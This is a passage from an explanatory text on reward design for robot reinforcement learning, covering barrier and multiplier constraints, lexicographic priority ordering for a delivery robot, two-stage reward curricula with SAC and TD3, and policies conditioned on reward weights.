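Kim and colleagues used a logarithmic barrier because methods with multipliers can be unstable and sensitive to their starting values. A barrier has its own difficulty, which is that an untrained robot breaks almost every limit and so has no valid score. They solved this by setting a temporary limit just above the robot's current performance:

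temporary limit = max(final limit, current value + a × final limit)

where a is a small positive number. Suppose the body may touch the ground on 1 per cent of steps, an untrained robot does so on 30 per cent, and a is 0.5. The temporary limit is then 30.5 per cent. Once the robot improves to 20 per cent, the limit tightens to 20.5 per cent, and so on down to 1 per cent.

### When limits cause trouble

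Some limits are impossible to meet. If vibration from the motors alone causes a jerk of 1, a robot with a limit of 0.5 is always over it. The multiplier then keeps rising, and eventually progress counts for so little that the robot stands still. With temporary limits, training can stall above the final one. In either case, the designer should check each term's average against its limit before looking for a fault in the learning algorithm.

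Loose limits cause the opposite problem. With a jerk limit of 9, the multiplier falls to zero and the robot walks as A, because nothing rewards it for being smoother than the limit requires. A designer who always prefers less jerk needs a small jerk penalty as well as a limit.

The multiplier can help with choosing the limit, because it shows how much more progress a higher limit would allow. In the example it settles around 0.6, so raising the limit from 5 to 6 should add 0.6 to progress, and the best mixture's progress does rise from 8.2 to 8.8.

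Changing the multiplier also changes the reward, which makes the critic's task harder. This may partly explain why SAC sometimes kept breaking its safety limit in the navigation tasks described earlier. Updating λ in smaller steps reduces the oscillation, but λ then takes longer to reach the right value.

### Putting objectives in order

A limit still allows trade-offs as long as the robot stays within it. A priority (or lexicographic) ordering allows none, because the robot considers a lower objective only to choose among options that are equally good on the higher ones.

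If low jerk strictly comes before speed, the robot chooses C from the four gaits and stands still. A tolerance makes this ordering more useful. If the robot accepts any gait within 3 of the lowest jerk, it can use B or C, and it chooses B because B is faster. With a tolerance of 5 it chooses D, so the tolerance works much like a limit on jerk.

Jia and How (2026), in *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences*, apply an ordering to a robot policy that has already finished training. Their simulated delivery robot should first avoid steps it can't climb and then, if possible, stay off lawns. At each planning step, the policy proposes 16 paths. The method adjusts each path in the direction

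−(∇f + λ∇g), with λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g)/‖∇g‖²)

where f is the cost of driving on lawns, g is the cost of impassable ground, ∇ is the slope of a cost, and φ is the rate at which g should fall. If avoiding the lawn already lowers g fast enough, λ is zero. Otherwise λ is just large enough to bring g down at the required rate, at least for small steps. The robot then discards all paths that are clearly worse on g, and compares the rest on f.

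Jia and How compared this with a weighted sum of the same two costs on 60 deliveries, repeated three times. For the weighted sum, they tried 12 settings on seven deliveries and tested the best three. One of those three appears here:

| Method | Deliveries completed | Deliveries with no lawn driving | Average distance on lawns | Average distance driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 44.3 | 17.3 | 9.2 m | 27.2 m |
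| Weighted sum | 50.7 | 23.0 | 6.3 m | 27.7 m |
| Priority ordering | 56.0 | 49.3 | 2.6 m | 36.9 m |

The ordering did better on every measure except distance driven, because it does not allow a higher-priority goal to be traded for a shorter route. Jia and How attribute its advantage to differences in route length. A long route can cross far more lawn than a short one, so a weight that keeps the priorities in the right order on one route may reverse them on another. More thorough tuning of the weight might have narrowed the gap.

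On tasks where a robot arm moved objects over short distances, a well-tuned weighted sum did about as well as the ordering but was harder to tune. In one task, the arm had to pass between obstacles by a requested route. Among weights from 0.001 to 1,000, each ten times the last, only a weight of 1 succeeded every time. The ordering succeeded at every setting from 0.1 to 1,000. The best weight also changed when the steering steps became larger.

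The method works only on paths close to those the policy proposes. In three of its 180 deliveries, it steered the robot to a place that looked good locally but from which the robot couldn't climb back onto the pavement.

### Adding the terms in stages

If the reward already favours the right behaviour but training misses it, the designer can keep the weights and change when they take effect. ANYmal and Solo12 learned to walk with penalties that grew gradually. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, tested a simpler version with two stages, using SAC and TD3. The agent first trains on the task terms alone, then on the full reward:

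r = task reward + w × constraint reward

Both algorithms learn from stored experience, so by recording both rewards at every step, the researchers could reuse all the data from the first stage in the second. They switched to the second stage once the critic's value estimates for the policy's actions had stayed high enough for a set period, which they took as a sign that the agent had learned the task.

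They tried this on 15 standard control tasks with an added penalty for large actions. The curriculum made little difference without the penalty and helped more as the penalty's weight increased. With a weight of 1, ordinary TD3 failed to learn several tasks and only learned to keep its actions small, while the two-stage version learned most of them. Resetting the networks at the switch removed much of the benefit, but clearing the stored experience made little difference, so the gain came mainly from starting the second stage with a policy that could already do the task.

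On a mobile robot with separate reward terms for speed, smoothness and staying near a planned path, SAC with the curriculum kept a high success rate at every weight up to 1. Agents trained with the curriculum earned about as much reward on the constraint terms as those trained without it, and more on the task. They would therefore score higher under the same weights, so a better policy existed than the one ordinary training found.

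A curriculum can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour, and it may hide the fault if the agent keeps the behaviour it learned in the first stage. It also adds a setting, the threshold for switching stages, which the researchers had to choose. In some tasks, a policy that succeeded in the first stage got worse in the second.

### One policy for every weight

The last option is to train a single policy that takes the weights as an input along with the state. At the start of each episode, the training program draws new weights at random, gives them to the actor and the critic, and uses them to calculate the reward. Afterwards, the designer can change the weights and see the result without retraining.

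Muslimani and colleagues recorded races for their preference data with a similar agent, which took a driving style as an input. This suggests that a designer can use one adjustable policy to produce varied behaviour, ask people which examples they prefer, and then choose weights that fit their answers.

An adjustable policy also greatly reduces the computation needed for sweeps, but the results depend on how well the policy performs at each setting. Near a switch point, the best behaviour changes abruptly, and a network that responds smoothly to its inputs may produce a poor blend of two gaits. The designer should therefore train a separate agent at the chosen weights and compare it with the adjustable policy. With SAC at a fixed temperature, the random weights used in training should have a constant overall scale, or the policy will become more or less random as the designer adjusts the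 weights.
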